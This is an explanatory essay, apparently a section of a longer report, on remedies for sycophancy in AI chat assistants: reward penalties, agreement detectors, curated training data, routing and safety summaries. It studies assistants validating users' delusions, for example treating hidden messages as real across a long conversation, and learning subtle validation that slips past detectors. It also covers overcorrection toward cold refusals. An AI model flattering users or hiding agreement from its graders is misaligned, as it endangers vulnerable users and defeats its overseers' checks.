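As before, *A* is 1 for an agreeing reply. The penalty applies only to prompts that convey a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from raising agreement above the reference policy's rate is

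λ\* = max{0, (1/β) · log(*m*₁ / *m*₀)}

with *m*₁ and *m*₀ as before the average weights of agreeing and other replies. If agreeing replies already have the lower weight, λ\* is zero and training proceeds unchanged.

In the invented example that starts from 30 per cent validation, the weakened primary signal and the thumbs signal together raised the rate to 34 per cent. The weights there were 1.22 and 1, so λ\* is log(1.22), or 0.2. Larger penalties lower the rate further:

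| Penalty | Net reward for validation | Rate of validation after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.2 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 30% |
| 1.2 | −1.0 | 14% |
| 2.3 | −2.1 | 5% |

The penalty of 0.2 only cancels the amplification, returning the model to the reference policy's rate of 30 per cent. Reaching the 14 per cent that the primary signal achieved at full strength takes a penalty of 1.2. A developer could therefore satisfy the theorem exactly and still release a model that validates this message 30 per cent of the time.

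An advantage of a minimal penalty is that the model keeps what it learned from the original reward about clarity or tone. The penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing reply by the same amount, so the relative probabilities among agreeing replies stay as the original reward set them, as do those among the other replies. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that do not raise agreement, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the policy trained without it.

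Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so they also propose a single penalty that holds agreement to the reference rate on average. Agreement can still rise for the people most at risk. Suppose the reference policy agrees 30 per cent of the time with everyone, but the reward for agreement is +1 with the half of users who crave affirmation and −0.6 with the other half. A shared penalty of 0.33 keeps the average at 30 per cent, but agreement rises to 46 per cent for the users who crave affirmation and falls to 14 per cent for the rest.

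Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward in best-of-*N* selection. No one has yet tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of a model's other abilities than a cruder one does.

### Missed agreement and lost comfort

The penalty depends on a detector that recognises agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest using another language model, a small classifier trained for the purpose, or a probe that reads the model's activations. All of them will make mistakes, because users often imply a belief without stating it and a neutral reply can be hard to tell from a soft endorsement. Training then tends to favour the kinds of agreement that the detector misses.

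Suppose that the reference policy validates the user in 30 per cent of replies, openly in 20 per cent ("the messages are real") and subtly in 10 per cent, such as by making a helpful table of the messages. The detector catches only open validation. With a penalty of 1.2, open validation falls to 8 per cent, but subtle validation rises to 14 per cent. Increasing the penalty to 3 lowers open validation to between 1 and 2 per cent and raises subtle validation to nearly 15 per cent. About one reply in six then still validates the user, although the detector catches almost none of them.

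*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the GPT-5 system card, accepts that subtler sycophancy is a large improvement on the obnoxious kind for now, but objects to OpenAI's sycophancy training on the grounds that a model which learns to hide its sycophancy from users is more dangerous in the long term. The numerical example supports this worry, though total validation in it falls by about half. Whether a subtle endorsement does more harm than an open one probably depends on the user. A sober table may persuade a deluded person more easily than gushing praise would.

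The detector can also err in the other direction by mistaking comfort for agreement, which makes the model cold. A user who writes that her mother has died and that she can't see how she will manage has not stated a false belief. But if the reference policy comforts her in 80 per cent of its replies and the detector flags that comfort, a penalty of 1.2 reduces the share to 55 per cent. To avoid this, the system has to judge whether a belief is false as well as whether the reply endorses it, and no grader can know whether a claim like "my boss shouted at me" is false.

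A model can be warm toward a user without agreeing with him. In an example from OpenAI, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model thanks him for saying how he feels and acknowledges that he is scared. It then tells him plainly that no aircraft can take or insert thoughts, offers calming exercises and suggests people he could talk to. A reward signal could train a model to make this distinction if its grader scored comfort and endorsement separately.

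Most of OpenAI's published tests cannot detect whether a model has become too cold. A refusal followed by a telephone number passes the "not_unsafe" test because it contains nothing disallowed. The clinicians, who rated whether replies were desirable, could have caught such replies. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also measured refusals of legitimate requests, and reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless ones or to add "unnecessarily judgmental caveats". That is good evidence against one form of overcorrection, but a model that answers every question can still be cold to someone who is grieving. Coldness can also undermine safety by sending users back to a more sycophantic model, as happened in August 2025, when OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers who missed its warmth.

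### Whether a remedy must act where the cause arose

A change to the reward can reduce validation even if models learned much of it by imitation earlier in training. The reweighting formula multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that depends only on the reward, whether the model learned the reply from web forums, example replies or an older assistant. In the table of penalties, a penalty of 2.3 would bring the reference policy's 30 per cent down to 5 per cent even if all of it had come from imitation.

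Experiments also suggest that preference training can reduce sycophancy even when nothing is removed from the earlier training data. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels on their preference pairs, models capitulated far less often than they had after supervised fine-tuning. In a study by Yang and colleagues, preference training made two of the three model families less likely to validate people who were at fault.

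The origin of a habit still matters in other ways. Training against a reply makes it less likely but never impossible, and later training can make it more likely again. Such training also works reliably only on prompts like those it used, whereas a habit learned from billions of words may appear anywhere. A model that has learned not to agree that television carries hidden messages may still agree that number plates do if no grader ever saw such a case.

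Drift is harder to correct for the same reason. In Shapira and colleagues' formula the prompt can be a whole conversation, so a penalty can apply at turn 200 just as it does at turn 1. But training has to include prompts that are 200 turns long. Otherwise the model has to generalise from short conversations to long ones, and drift is a failure to do that. If developers sample conversations in proportion to real traffic, very long ones will be scarce, and each takes far more compute to process than a single question.

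What a model learns from long conversations also depends on where they come from. Replaying old transcripts teaches it to recover from the mistakes of the model that wrote them. Simulated users let it learn from its own mistakes, but only with the kinds of people the simulation can imitate. OpenAI credits its simulations with "continued improvements in safety performance" but does not say whether it trains on them or only tests with them.

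Graders must also look beyond single replies. In the medication example, the table of messages at turn 120 and the earlier remark about a striking coincidence would each pass most checks alone. The harm comes from the combined effect of the replies. A reward for the whole conversation could reflect that harm, but it would not show which of 200 replies to change, so the model would need many more examples to learn from it.

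### Curated training data

Yang and colleagues argue that changing preference training alone may not be enough to prevent sycophancy, and that prevention should start with choosing the text used for pre-training and SFT. They cite earlier work that reduced sycophancy with synthetic SFT examples or by fine-tuning only the parts of a model most responsible for it. Their study did not train a model on curated data, so it shows where such data might help but does not measure how much it would help.

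The invented example suggests that better SFT data would let a developer use a smaller penalty, which does much less damage when the detector is wrong. To bring validation from 30 per cent down to 1 when the other signals reward it by 0.2, the developer needs a penalty of about 3.9. If better SFT data had already lowered the starting rate to 2 per cent, a penalty of 0.9 would be enough. With the detector that mistakes comfort for agreement, the bereaved user would then receive comfort in 62 per cent of replies, compared with about 7 per cent under the larger penalty.

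It would be better to add examples that teach the model when to pair warmth with disagreement than to delete warm replies, because most people who are told they have shown courage deserve to hear it. For instance, the examples could congratulate someone who has left a bad job and express concern to someone who has stopped taking an antipsychotic. More than 170 clinicians helped with the October 2025 update, and some of them wrote ideal replies to mental-health prompts. OpenAI does not state whether those replies became SFT examples, but this remedy needs examples like them.

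Later training stages need monitoring even when the data is good. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most during reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, long after SFT. OpenAI says its alignment work on GPT-6 Astra ranged from choosing the mix of pre-training data to grading replies in reinforcement learning, but most of the results it reports for that work concern software agents, not conversation.

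### Interventions during the conversation

Some remedies change what happens while a person is using ChatGPT, without changing the model's weights. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced reminders in long sessions that ask whether it is a good time for a break and offer a "Keep chatting" button. A break may help a tired user notice how late it is, but the conversation is unchanged when he returns. A user who believes he is receiving special messages through ChatGPT also has a strong reason to keep chatting.

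Routing changes which model writes the next reply. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to GPT-4o users who had reacted strongly to the change. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), he explained that the system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Routing let OpenAI protect people who had chosen the older model without withdrawing it, and it took effect at once, whereas retraining takes much longer.

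Memory can improve safety as well as weaken it. In 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when a serious concern arises. Unlike ordinary memory snippets, they preserve the reason for concern. On GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI measured a 39 per cent improvement in safe replies across separate conversations for suicide and self-harm, and a 52 per cent improvement for harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error could make the model treat a healthy person as a danger to themselves.

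The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so a person who is deluded but not in immediate danger may never have one. Routing could also miss such a person, because it depends on recognising a sensitive message, and a request to sort the hidden messages by date might not look like one. Even if the request did trigger a switch to another model, that model would still read the earlier conversation, including more than a hundred turns in which the assistant had treated the hidden messages as real.
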